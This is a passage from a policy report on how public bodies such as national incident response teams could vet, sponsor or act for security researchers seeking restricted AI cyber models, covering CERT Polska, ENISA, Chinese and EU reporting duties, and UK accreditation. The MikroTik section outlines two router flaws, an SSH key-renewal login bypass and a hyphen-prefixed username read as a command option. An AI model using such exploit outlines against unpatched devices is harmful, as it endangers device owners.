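If a parliament orders its national team to vet every researcher in the country who wants access to a restricted model but doesn't fund new staff, either applications will wait for months or the team will approve people after only a cursory identity check. A private security laboratory might be very good at judging exploits but lack a public mandate. A researcher it turned down could fairly question its authority, and she might have no ombudsman or court to complain to.

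A mandate for one task doesn't automatically cover another. European data protection law, for example, restricts who may process criminal records, so a team mandated to handle vulnerability reports would probably need new legal authority to run background checks on the people who send them.

### From the Morris worm to NIS2

In November 1988, a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, copied itself across the early internet and overloaded many of the computers it reached. Administrators had no central place to share what they knew. DARPA therefore asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to set up what became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC had government funding but could not order companies to fix flaws. Since 2000 it has pressured slow companies by normally publishing a flaw 45 days after reporting it to them, whether or not a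 fix is available.

Many countries have created national incident response teams, which collect reports of attacks, warn the public, help victims contain the damage and coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The Polish team, CERT Polska, also publishes a list of malicious websites and scans Polish organisations' sites for weaknesses.

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires each member state to designate one CSIRT as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as a "trusted intermediary" between the person who finds a flaw and the maker of the product. The researcher who found the flaw in the compression library could report it to her country's coordinator, which would find the right maintainers, help her with the report and negotiate a publication date. If the flaw affected products in several countries, her coordinator would work with the coordinators there.

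NIS2 also requires governments to give their CSIRTs adequate resources, but it doesn't specify how many staff they need. Countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and some still hadn't done so in November 2026, according to Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026).

The directive doesn't task coordinators with judging researchers. It requires governments to let people report flaws anonymously, since a coordinator can test a flaw without knowing who found it. Vouching for a researcher is different because the developer wants to know about the person. A team that has handled someone's anonymous reports for years may have good evidence of her skill without knowing her name.

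### CERT Polska and the MikroTik flaws

The most detailed public account of a national team using restricted access comes from Poland. CERT Polska studied RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026), the team used GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and GPT‑5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme for government agencies. On 5 September 2026 it announced six vulnerabilities.

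Two of them together let an attacker take over a router without a password:

1. The attacker connects through SSH, a standard way of administering machines remotely, and asks the router to renew the encryption keys before the login is complete. The router then wrongly skips the rest of the login.
2. The attacker supplies a username that begins with a hyphen. The router passes it to another program, which can misread it as an instruction and open a session with full administrator rights.

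A scan on the day of the announcement found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet, though it did not check how many were vulnerable.

CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) describes how Sławomir Rozbicki, a researcher on the team, found flaws and reported them to MikroTik. MikroTik released patches on 3 September, sooner than the team expected. When the team compared the old and new versions to check whether the reported flaws were gone, it noticed that RouterOS now rejected usernames starting with a hyphen, which none of its reports had covered.

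Administrators had meanwhile posted logs online that showed a failed login by a user called "-2", followed by the creation of a powerful account in the same session. By combining the two clues, CERT Polska identified the username flaw, one of the six, within an hour and sent MikroTik a working proof-of-concept script. MikroTik had already fixed the flaw, and attackers had been using it since at least 2 September.

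The work was still valuable, and much of it depended on people who could read unfamiliar code and recognise an attack from two odd log entries. The case doesn't show how many false leads the models produced or what Rozbicki would have found without them. It is also one success the team chose to publish, so it can't show how often such projects succeed.

### ENISA, CERT-EU and the 95% figure

ENISA had to approach OpenAI for months before it got access in July, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. It then found four flaws in software used by EU institutions. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program accepted account-recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account.

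In November, ENISA published a joint report with CERT-EU, the incident response team for the EU's own institutions, on a review of 27 software projects. They used several frontier models, including some from OpenAI. OpenAI highlights that software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed, or about 84.

The 95% figure covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the total number of potential issues or explain how ENISA and CERT-EU chose the 27 projects. If the models had flagged 400 issues and staff had sent on the 88 most convincing, the figure would measure the staff's judgement at least as much as the models' accuracy. A genuine issue may also be too minor for an attacker to use. OpenAI also sells some of the models, so it has an interest in quoting the most favourable number.

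Reports that arrive from the general public do much worse. OpenSSL received just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, and 43 led to a published CVE entry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The two rates measure different things, because a maintainer can confirm an ordinary bug that never gets a CVE entry. But part of the gap probably comes from who checks a report before a maintainer sees it.

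Anthropic claims a rate of 94.2%, similar to ENISA's, for the flaws its models find in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, questioned how it treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports his count of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register in early November. He counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which leaves 5,276, or 72%. If duplicates count as real flaws, which in a sense they are, the share rises to about 94%. A maintainer still has to read each duplicate, so the lower figure may be the better guide to the work involved.

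### Using a model and deciding who else may use it

CERT Polska and ENISA have shown that public teams can use these models well, but deciding who else should have access takes different skills. The people best at studying a router's software may be poor choices to vouch for researchers, which requires checking a stranger's history, noticing when a referee is being evasive, and explaining a refusal that may end up in court.

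OpenAI names several public bodies with access to its cyber models, including ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. All appear as users, and OpenAI doesn't mention any that sponsors outside researchers or has been asked to. Under Daybreak's ordinary rules, a team could not lend its account to an outsider.

The European Commission comes closest to making a request. It plans to write a "blueprint for structured access" with ENISA to help public and private organisations in Europe get access to advanced models for cybersecurity. This could lead to something like vouching for organisations, but the Commission's description doesn't mention individuals. The EU also plans a voluntary scheme to pair organisations with maintainers of critical open-source projects, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity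 challenges*. The Commission calls this sponsorship, but the sponsor would support a project, not take responsibility for somebody's use of a model.

ENISA would also be brokering access that it has struggled to get for itself. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings about Mythos without a breakthrough, and that Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to press their case. ENISA eventually got Mythos 5 but not the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine. Its public mandate from the EU did not oblige Anthropic, an American company, to provide access, so an agency in this position can recommend researchers but can't guarantee them accounts.

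Running the model on a researcher's behalf fits the existing mandate much better. When the researcher reports the compression flaw to her national coordinator, helping her and persuading the maintainers are already part of the coordinator's job. The coordinator could use its own access to write the exploit, test it and show the maintainers the result, much as CERT Polska sent MikroTik a working script. The developer would have to agree that this counts as the coordinator's own work. The coordinator would not need to judge the researcher's character, because she would never use the model. She could even stay anonymous if the coordinator kept the exploit to itself.

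### More work, and in places fewer people

AI helped double the number of flaws discovered in a year, according to VulnCheck research described in The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers in the EU have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting to the national incident response teams designated as coordinators.

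Incident response work also comes in bursts. In the autumn of 2026, a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, led several European governments to take sites offline until they could fix them. Infobae also lists attacks on supermarket refrigeration in at least nine European countries and on blood banks in France and elsewhere. During such emergencies, managers would reasonably take staff off vetting, leaving nobody to review applications from researchers who need access to help with the response.

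There are few comparable figures on the size of each national team. ENISA scores countries' cybersecurity, and Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026) reports an EU average of 71.53 out of 100. Twenty-two of the 27 member states scored between 60 and 80, two scored higher, and three between 40 and 60. These scores are a poor guide to spare capacity because they track national policy and practice, so a country with an excellent strategy could score well even if its team were small.

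The United States shows how quickly capacity can fall. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lost nearly a third of its roughly 3,400 staff during 2025, though the figure doesn't show how many of them handled vulnerabilities. CISA also funds the CVE list, which the non-profit MITRE runs. In April 2025, MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. Disruption to the list would also affect vetting, because Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as evidence that a testing firm is competent.

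In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive and patch vulnerabilities faster, which should involve CISA. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the programme will work "using the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". Unless CISA drops other work, it will have a larger mandate but the same capacity.

### How many researchers a team could handle

A rough estimate needs only a few assumptions. Suppose each member of a team works 1,500 hours a year after holidays and training, and the team can spare 5% of its time for restricted models. If it has s members and each case takes h hours, it can handle

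N = (s × 1,500 × 0.05) / h = 75s / h

cases a year. With two hours per applicant, a team of 30 could vet 1,125 people. Two hours is enough to check a passport, read some past reports and call a referee. A proper interview and a practical test might take eight. Hosting would add supervision, which at 15 minutes a week comes to 13 hours a year for each researcher. Running the model on someone's behalf might take 20 hours a case. All of these figures are illustrative.

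| Task | Hours per case | Team of 10 | Team of 30 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic vetting | 2 | 375 | 1,125 | 3,750 |
| Vetting with interview and test | 8 | 93 | 281 | 937 |
| Basic vetting, then hosting for a year | 15 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Running the model on request | 20 | 37 | 112 | 375 |

The figures in each row are for a team that spends all of its spare time on that task. The team can also approve fewer new people after the first year, because approvals should expire and rechecks take time. Suppose the team of 30 approves everyone after basic vetting, nobody leaves, and each yearly recheck takes an hour. In the second year, rechecking 1,125 people uses half of the team's 2,250 hours, which leaves time for about 560 newcomers. In the third year, it has time for about 280. The total can never exceed 2,250 people, because rechecking that many would take all of the team's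 hours.

Basic vetting looks manageable. Mosk counted roughly 7,200 outside individuals and teams as credited finders in 2024. Checking them at two hours each would take 14,400 hours, a year's work for fewer than ten full-time staff worldwide. But checking each researcher with little on record would take closer to eight hours than two, and these researchers most need an intermediary.

A small team would also have trouble keeping the work going. For a team of ten, 5% is half of one person's job. If that person falls ill or moves to a bank that pays twice as much, vetting for the whole country may stop. Several small countries could share a vetting office if each gave it a mandate.

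Hiring more people would help only if it happened quickly. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to become about as capable as the leading models within 9 to 12 months. A government that waits for the next annual budget, advertises the posts and trains the recruits could easily take longer.

### Why a public team may refuse too often

Like a university's lawyers, a national team has more to lose from one bad approval than to gain from many good ones, and its mistakes are more public. If a researcher it approved attacks a hospital, newspapers will name the team, and a minister may have to explain the decision in parliament. But patients will never hear about the approved researcher who finds a flaw that would have let criminals into the systems of 50 hospitals.

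Drug regulators have long faced the same imbalance. Patients harmed by an approved drug can appear on television, but usually nobody knows which patients would have lived if the regulator had approved a drug sooner. Patient groups have sometimes corrected this by campaigning for faster decisions. Security researchers are fewer and attract less public sympathy, so they would probably have less success with similar campaigns.

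A national CSIRT has one reason to approve researchers more readily than an ordinary licensing office would. It depends on researchers to report flaws, and may lose the goodwill of those it turns away. If a researcher it approved reports a serious hole in the country's tax system, the team can fix it and take some of the credit. This reward is much smaller than the blame for an attack, and it goes to the people who handle vulnerabilities, so the effect would be weaker if a separate legal department made the decisions.

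An understaffed team can more easily hide its caution by leaving a researcher's application in a queue, which doesn't look like a decision and avoids the reasons and appeal that a formal rejection may involve. A deadline would help, because if the team hadn't answered within two weeks, for instance, the developer could decide without it and not count the silence against the researcher. The team could also publish how many applicants it approved, refused and failed to answer, so that a legislature could see if it was refusing nearly everybody.

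Another way to reduce the team's fear of blame is to have it only confirm facts about a researcher's record and leave the decision to the developer. For example, it could confirm that she has reported twelve valid flaws since 2021 and kept to the agreed publication dates. The team would then be at fault only if its records were wrong. At ten minutes a request, the team of 30 could answer 13,500 requests a year in the same spare time. It would need the researcher's consent and some way of linking her to reports she had sent under a pseudonym, such as a message signed with the same cryptographic key. This would help researchers who already work with the team, but not capable researchers who have never reported a flaw to it.

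## Neutrality under state reporting duties and intelligence ties

A national team that tests an exploit on a researcher's behalf learns about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The software's maker wants that information to write a patch, while an intelligence agency may want to use it to break into computers. Whether a researcher can safely bring a flaw to the team therefore depends on whom else the team tells, by choice or because the law requires it.

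### Neutrality, independence and good faith

An intermediary is neutral if it doesn't pass what it learns to a party that would use that information against those it serves, including the researcher and the software's maker and users. The information may be the flaw, the researcher's prompts or her real name.

An institution is independent if nobody outside it controls its decisions. A private laboratory can be independent and still sell flaws to an intelligence service. A team inside a ministry isn't independent, but it can be neutral if the law forbids it to share researchers' findings with intelligence services and it obeys. Staff can act in good faith, wanting every flaw fixed as soon as possible, and still have a legal duty to hand one over to the state.

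A sponsor can report misuse and remain neutral. It can tell researchers in advance that it will report signs of an attack to the AI developer, and they can decide whether to accept that condition. But this doesn't justify telling a spy agency about a flaw that a researcher found while following the rules.

### China's vulnerability rules

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on security flaws, which took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, explain what the rules require of companies that provide hardware or software. Together with the sharing that follows, the process has four steps:

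1. The company learns of a flaw in its product, perhaps from a researcher. It must check the flaw, assess the possible damage and arrange a fix.
2. Within two days, it must report the flaw to a database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report has to include the product's model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do.
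3. The ministry passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police, and to CNCERT/CC, China's national incident response team.
4. CNCERT/CC distributes flaws to partner organisations through a database of its own.

A company that refuses to correct a breach can face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000. The manager responsible can also face a smaller fine.

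The rules encourage other people to report flaws to the state but do not require it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it, unless they go through a joint assessment with the maker and the authorities. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed will normally tell the maker, which must then tell the ministry within two days, so the information reaches the state even though the researcher had no duty to report it.

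The authorities may expect more than the written rules require. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* mentions press reports that China penalised Alibaba over the way it reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation. Log4j is Apache's software, not Alibaba's, so the penalty would suggest that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's products. The rules are still current and appear in the guide to Chinese law by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

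### Evidence that the reports reach hackers

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traced where the flaws could go after the ministry received them. The rules require the ministry to share the flaws with the police and CNCERT/CC. Cary and Del Rosso also found a list of the organisations that receive flaws from CNCERT/CC's database. The list included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

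The list shows that an intelligence office could receive the reports, but not what the office did with them. CNCERT/CC may well share them in good faith. Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* describes CNCERT/CC's database as a conventional one, meant to catalogue flaws and warn defenders. An employee who sends a warning to every partner may sincerely want to protect them all, but the intelligence office is one of those partners and would receive the warning too.

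The Ministry of State Security also runs its own vulnerability database. The 2021 rules list it, under the name of the assessment centre that operates it, as one of four places where people are welcome to report flaws. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded from a statistical analysis of the database's publication dates that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Cary and Del Rosso say the ministry wiped historical data from the database's website after the study appeared. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that the company also found altered records. A backlog could explain slow publication, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for altering the records afterwards.

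Some of the best-known figures come from Cary and Del Rosso, who write that 151 companies give this database at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They calculated these minimums from the conditions of membership rather than by counting submissions. For example, a top-tier company has to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year. The database doesn't show which company submitted which flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether members meet their quotas.

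Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT/CC's database published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. The database normally published a flaw once the maker released a patch, so they infer that the ministry was not telling makers about the flaws it received. A foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry and got no reports about its products in return. But this account comes from one unnamed company, and the threat of fines may also have led researchers to report fewer flaws.

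Microsoft thought the rules had "likely" contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, treats it as established that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

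A researcher can judge a possible sponsor without knowing which of them is right. CNCERT/CC could not honestly promise her that a flaw would not reach the intelligence service, because one of the service's offices is a CNCERT/CC partner. It therefore fails the test of neutrality, however rarely the office uses what it receives.

AI could greatly increase the number of flaws found. The Chinese security company 360 says its AI tool has found 3,432 and that Chinese authorities have confirmed 105 of them, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters could not verify these figures. If the total of 3,432 is accurate, one tool has found more flaws than all 151 companies must submit in a year.

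### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union introduced a narrower duty on 11 September 2026. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, a manufacturer has to report a flaw once it learns that attackers are exploiting it. A researcher's own authorised test doesn't count as an attack. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists the deadlines:

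- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

The manufacturer reports once, through a platform that ENISA operates. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) explains that the report goes to ENISA and to the coordinating CSIRT in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. That CSIRT then shares it with the coordinating CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold.

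Before the law passed, dozens of security experts objected to this plan in an October 2023 open letter. They warned that many government agencies would have access to a constantly updated collection of unpatched flaws, which criminals could steal and intelligence agencies could exploit. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and a rule that manufacturers report flaws only after a fix was available. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the bug bounty industry, had told The Record in 2021 that she feared other governments would copy China's two-day rule and gather a "treasure trove" of unpatched bugs that their adversaries could steal.

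The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed the first CSIRT to delay sharing a report with the others. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when it may do this. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, ordinary confidentiality rules must be insufficient, and at least one of four conditions must apply:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
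- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an exploit from it.
- The other teams can protect their countries with only part of the information.
- The CSIRT learned of the flaw through a coordinated disclosure in which it is the trusted intermediary.

In the last case, the team waits until the parties to the disclosure consent, which gives the researcher some influence over the timing. The team may also withhold a report from another CSIRT if it has good reason to doubt that the CSIRT can keep it confidential, for instance after a break-in. These delays don't apply to ENISA, which normally sees everything immediately. In particularly exceptional cases, a manufacturer can limit what ENISA receives at the 72-hour stage to general information about the product and the exploit.

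The regulation deals mainly with the danger of theft. A CSIRT may hold back a report because a neighbouring team runs outdated software, but the regulation does not list that team's close ties to an intelligence service as a ground for doing so. It also omits the ban on intelligence use that the experts had requested.

The EU's duty still exposes much less than China's, because it covers only flaws already being exploited. An intelligence agency gains less from a flaw that a criminal has started to use and the maker is about to fix. But attackers often start before a patch exists. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* cites Google's incident responders, who put the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning a week before the patch. Many early warnings will therefore describe flaws that nobody can yet patch.

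Defenders need those warnings too. The MikroTik case from Poland ended six days before the duty began. If the attacks had come two weeks later, MikroTik would have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning about them, and teams across Europe could have started protecting vulnerable routers.

The platform has little track record so far, and there seem to be no public figures on how many reports it has received. According to Mondaq, when it opened, manufacturers had no official list of factors for working out which country's team to report to, although choosing the wrong one could invalidate a report. Open-source foundations and similar bodies that qualify as "stewards" have more time to prepare, because their reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

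### Intelligence agencies in Britain and the United States

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations deal with serious attacks and accepts reports of flaws. It is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and hacks into computers to collect information. This is a closer organisational tie than that of CNCERT/CC, which has an intelligence office among its partners.

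When GCHQ learns of a previously unknown flaw, it has to weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the value of keeping the flaw for spying. Governments call this an equities process, after the competing interests involved. GCHQ's process, which it outlined publicly in 2018, starts from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. Specialists assess the flaw, and the hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC.

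The United States published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017. Representatives of several agencies, including the National Security Agency, the CIA and civilian departments such as Commerce, decide together whether to disclose a vulnerability. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as designed to be transparent and generally favourable to disclosure.

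The British and American rules are considerably better for researchers than China's. Neither country makes manufacturers tell the government about every flaw they learn of, and both governments presume by default that the maker should know. The rules are published, but decisions about individual flaws are secret, so a researcher can't check whether an agency withheld a particular flaw from its maker or learned of it from her report.

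Western governments also have a use for security flaws. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report which argued that the United States needed to strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive. Researchers might therefore want more than a Western team's word that it won't pass on a flaw they report for use in an attack, though this doesn't show that any team has done so.

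The case for keeping flaws secret may be getting weaker. Che argues that AI is giving ordinary users access to flaws that governments used to hoard. If several people are likely to find the same flaw within months, a government that keeps it secret leaves its own hospitals exposed to all of them. Yet a flaw can remain useful for spying even after a patch is released. A week after the disclosure of the PHP flaw that forced European governments to take sites offline, the United States had patched just over a quarter of its exposed services and China 4%, according to figures Che cites from the data company Censys.

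### One router flaw under three legal systems

Suppose a national team sponsors a researcher and can read her prompts. On day 0, she uses the model to find a serious flaw in a commercial router and tells the manufacturer. On day 10 the manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw, and on day 20 it releases a patch. The researcher, sponsor and manufacturer are all in China, all in the same EU country, or all in the United States.

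| Day | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manufacturer learns of the flaw | Two-day deadline starts | No duty to tell the state | No general duty to tell the state |
| 2 | Ministry has the report and shares it with the police and CNCERT/CC, whose partners may see it later | No change | No change |
| 10: manufacturer learns of attacks | State already knows | 24-hour deadline starts | Manufacturer may choose to tell the government |
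| 11 to 13 | No change | Coordinator and ENISA get the early warning, then the full notification; other coordinators may have to wait | No change |
| 20: patch available | Researcher may publish | Final report due by day 34 | Researcher may publish if she and the manufacturer agree |

The table leaves out the earliest leak. In all three places, the sponsor can learn of the flaw from the researcher's prompts on day 0, before any legal deadline, and so can the AI developer if it retains the prompts. If the sponsor were the NCSC, staff of an intelligence agency could know about the flaw two days before a Chinese manufacturer would have to report it, although the agency's staff would operate under much better rules about what to do next.

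If the sponsor could not read the prompts, the state would usually not learn of the flaw until day 2 in China and day 11 in the EU. In the United States, it might not learn of the flaw until everyone else did. Keeping prompts private therefore protects a researcher for far longer in Europe than in China, where the manufacturer's reporting duty soon removes most of the benefit.

In China, on a strict reading of the rules, she could also break them by using a foreign model if its developer kept her prompts, because an overseas organisation would then have details of an unpublished flaw. A domestic tool such as 360's would avoid that problem, but its operator would be subject to Chinese law.

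A European researcher's protection depends partly on which CSIRT handles the case. Suppose CERT Polska is coordinating disclosure of a flaw in a MikroTik router, and attacks begin before there is a patch. MikroTik, a Latvian company, would presumably report to the Latvian CSIRT. A CSIRT can wait for consent before sharing a manufacturer's report when it is both the first to receive the report and the trusted intermediary. The Latvian CSIRT is not the intermediary, so it would need one of the other grounds to delay sharing it.

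If the flaw were in the compression library instead, the volunteers who maintain it would generally have no duty to report it. But a company that sells a product containing the library could have that duty once it learned that attackers were exploiting the flaw in that product.

### Vouching without seeing the findings

The simplest protection is for the national team to vet a person without seeing the flaws she discovers. It checks her identity and record, tells the AI developer the result, and has no access to her account. She reports flaws directly to the manufacturer. The team cannot pass on a flaw it has never seen, so she doesn't have to trust its promises or understand its relationship with the intelligence services.

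This arrangement conflicts with the case for having national teams run the model on a researcher's behalf, because running it gives the team both the unpatched flaw and a working exploit. A team with close intelligence ties should probably vouch for people and leave the exploit work to another organisation. A team with strong legal protection and no such ties could reasonably do both.

Keeping the team away from her prompts also means it can't notice if she starts planning an attack, so the developer would have to do that monitoring alone. Penalising the team for missing warning signs would then be unfair, but the developer could still have someone inspect the team's vetting files.

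The team would still have a list of people who can use a restricted model, and an intelligence agency might want to recruit or watch those people. The team should therefore delete the supporting documents once the time for inspections and appeals has passed, and keep only what it needs for the next renewal.

### Legal firewalls

Some teams need to see findings, for example because they host the model. A law could forbid these teams to tell anyone about flaws found by a sponsored researcher, except the affected product's maker and the defenders who need a warning. It would also have to exempt those flaws from the equities process, in which officials could otherwise lawfully decide to keep them secret for spying. The teams would need separate staff and computer systems, because the law would offer little protection if an intelligence officer could search the same database.

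A breach would be hard to detect from outside. An independent inspector could examine the logs of who opened each report. The inspector could also submit a report about an invented flaw in a server the inspector controls, then watch for attempts to exploit it. An attempt would be strong evidence of a leak, but seeing none would prove little, because a careful agency might check the report first or save the flaw for later.

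A government can also change the law. In 1942, the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records so that other agencies could use them in the war effort. A developer could reduce the damage by requiring sponsors to delete findings once a patch is available, so that a new law would expose only the flaws still awaiting a patch rather than years of research.

### Non-state sponsors and a choice of several

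A university, foundation or bounty platform doesn't answer to an intelligence agency, but it must obey the law where it operates. Moussouris warned in 2021 that Western bounty platforms might have to give the Chinese ministry any flaws that Chinese researchers reported through them, including flaws in the products of companies outside China. Her warning doesn't show that any platform has done so.

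Private and academic bodies can also share flaws without being ordered to. Cary and Del Rosso found that Vulbox, a Chinese bounty marketplace, and a vulnerability database run by Shanghai Jiao Tong University both supply flaws to CNCERT/CC. Cary and Del Rosso also link the university to Chinese military hacking. Western universities and security companies may work for defence or intelligence agencies too. A developer should therefore ask every possible sponsor who funds it, which agencies it works for and who can read researchers' findings.

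Letting researchers choose among several sponsors would help because researchers don't all fear the same government. A British researcher who is uneasy about GCHQ could go through a foundation, while one who works for a defence contractor might be happy with the NCSC. Sponsors would also have a reason to publish their rules if researchers could go elsewhere. The developer would still need to hold every sponsor to the same minimum standard.

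The choice of sponsor doesn't change which law applies. A manufacturer in the EU has to report to the coordinator for its main establishment, whoever vouched for the researcher, and a Chinese manufacturer still has two days to report. A sponsor should therefore tell the researcher, before she starts, which authorities may learn of a flaw and when. If she thinks one of them would misuse a particular kind of flaw, she can decide not to look for it.

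## Accrediting people and controlling settings: the Five Safes

An institution that hosts a restricted model can see unpatched flaws and working exploits, so it needs rules on who may enter, what they may work on and what they may take away. Statistical offices have long had such rules for confidential records. Many use a framework called the Five Safes, which covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs.

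### Five questions about confidential records

In 2003, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) was planning a facility where academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. The plan had four headings, and by 2008 ONS had added a fifth, for the data. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes how the resulting framework spread to countries such as Australia, Mexico and Norway, and into British law.

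Each heading stands for a question:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the records, and does the public benefit?
- Safe people: do the researchers have the necessary skills, and will they follow the rules?
- Safe settings: where can they see the records, and could they copy them?
- Safe data: do the records contain more detail than the project needs?
- Safe outputs: could a reader identify somebody from the results?

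### From training to output checking in the UK

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets British public authorities share de-identified records, which no longer contain names or other direct identifiers, for research in the public interest. Everyone who uses the records under this power needs accreditation. Suppose an economist wants to study how school results affect later earnings. She could use a dataset that links the two, as more than 70 projects already do according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*. ADR UK is a publicly funded programme for research on government records. She would go through five steps:

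1. She gets accreditation. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a free course on handling confidential data, passes a test and signs a declaration. Full accreditation lasts five years, and she must pass the test again to renew it.
2. She applies for approval of the project. Officials check that it is feasible, ethics specialists assess it, and the owners of the data decide whether to agree.
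3. She books a place to work. For the most sensitive datasets, she has to use a secure room at ONS or a SafePod, a small secure room usually at a university. For others, she may work from her office or home if her employer meets ONS's security standards. ONS monitors her use, bans phones except for login codes and forbids access from abroad.
4. She sees de-identified records from the datasets approved for her project.
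5. She asks trained staff to check her results before they leave. ONS does not let her take out machine-learning model files.

The Research Accreditation Panel oversees the process. A project must show public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, enough protection for privacy, and a completed ethical review (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel*, 2026).

People with less experience can get provisional accreditation for three years. They need a fully accredited supervisor at the same organisation, who directs their work and accepts responsibility if they break the rules. This arrangement is close to sponsoring and already operates nationally.

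The scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 secure environments and nearly 1,300 projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). The ONS environment alone had 868 active projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the past year (ONS publishes the figures quarterly).

Accreditation takes three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, and project approval takes about ten weeks. The panel causes little of that delay, but the owners of the data can take several weeks. The UK Statistics Authority's article on the panel's first five years, *Research Accreditation Panel*, reports that the panel's average review fell from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 in 2025. Officials now approve simple, low-risk projects by themselves. These projects make up 55% of the total and take 0.63 days on average.

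Checking the results adds more time. During one busy period before July 2025, ONS told researchers that clearance was averaging close to 15 working days. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) explains that ONS introduced a single clearance level in June 2024 to make the process faster. If clearance took 15 working days, an economist whose analysis took one afternoon would wait about 13 weeks between applying and getting her table.

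### Penalties and known breaches

ONS can suspend a researcher who breaks its rules, and the UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation from a person, a project or an environment. Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information, knowingly or recklessly, can go to prison for up to two years. Universities add their own rules. The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* gives users 24 hours to report a suspected breach.

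There seems to be no public count of breaches under the Act, so it is hard to know how well these controls work. The best-documented recent failure happened at UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on more than 500,000 volunteers and runs its own approval process. In April 2026, it found data on individual participants for sale on Chinese shopping websites. Somebody had exported the data from UK Biobank's research platform, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

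UK Biobank had given the data to researchers at three academic institutions. Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions* reports that UK Biobank suspended the institutions and the individuals responsible, and that there was no evidence of a sale. The websites removed the listings, but other copies may exist. Approving the researchers did not prevent the breach, because the platform let them export data about individual people.

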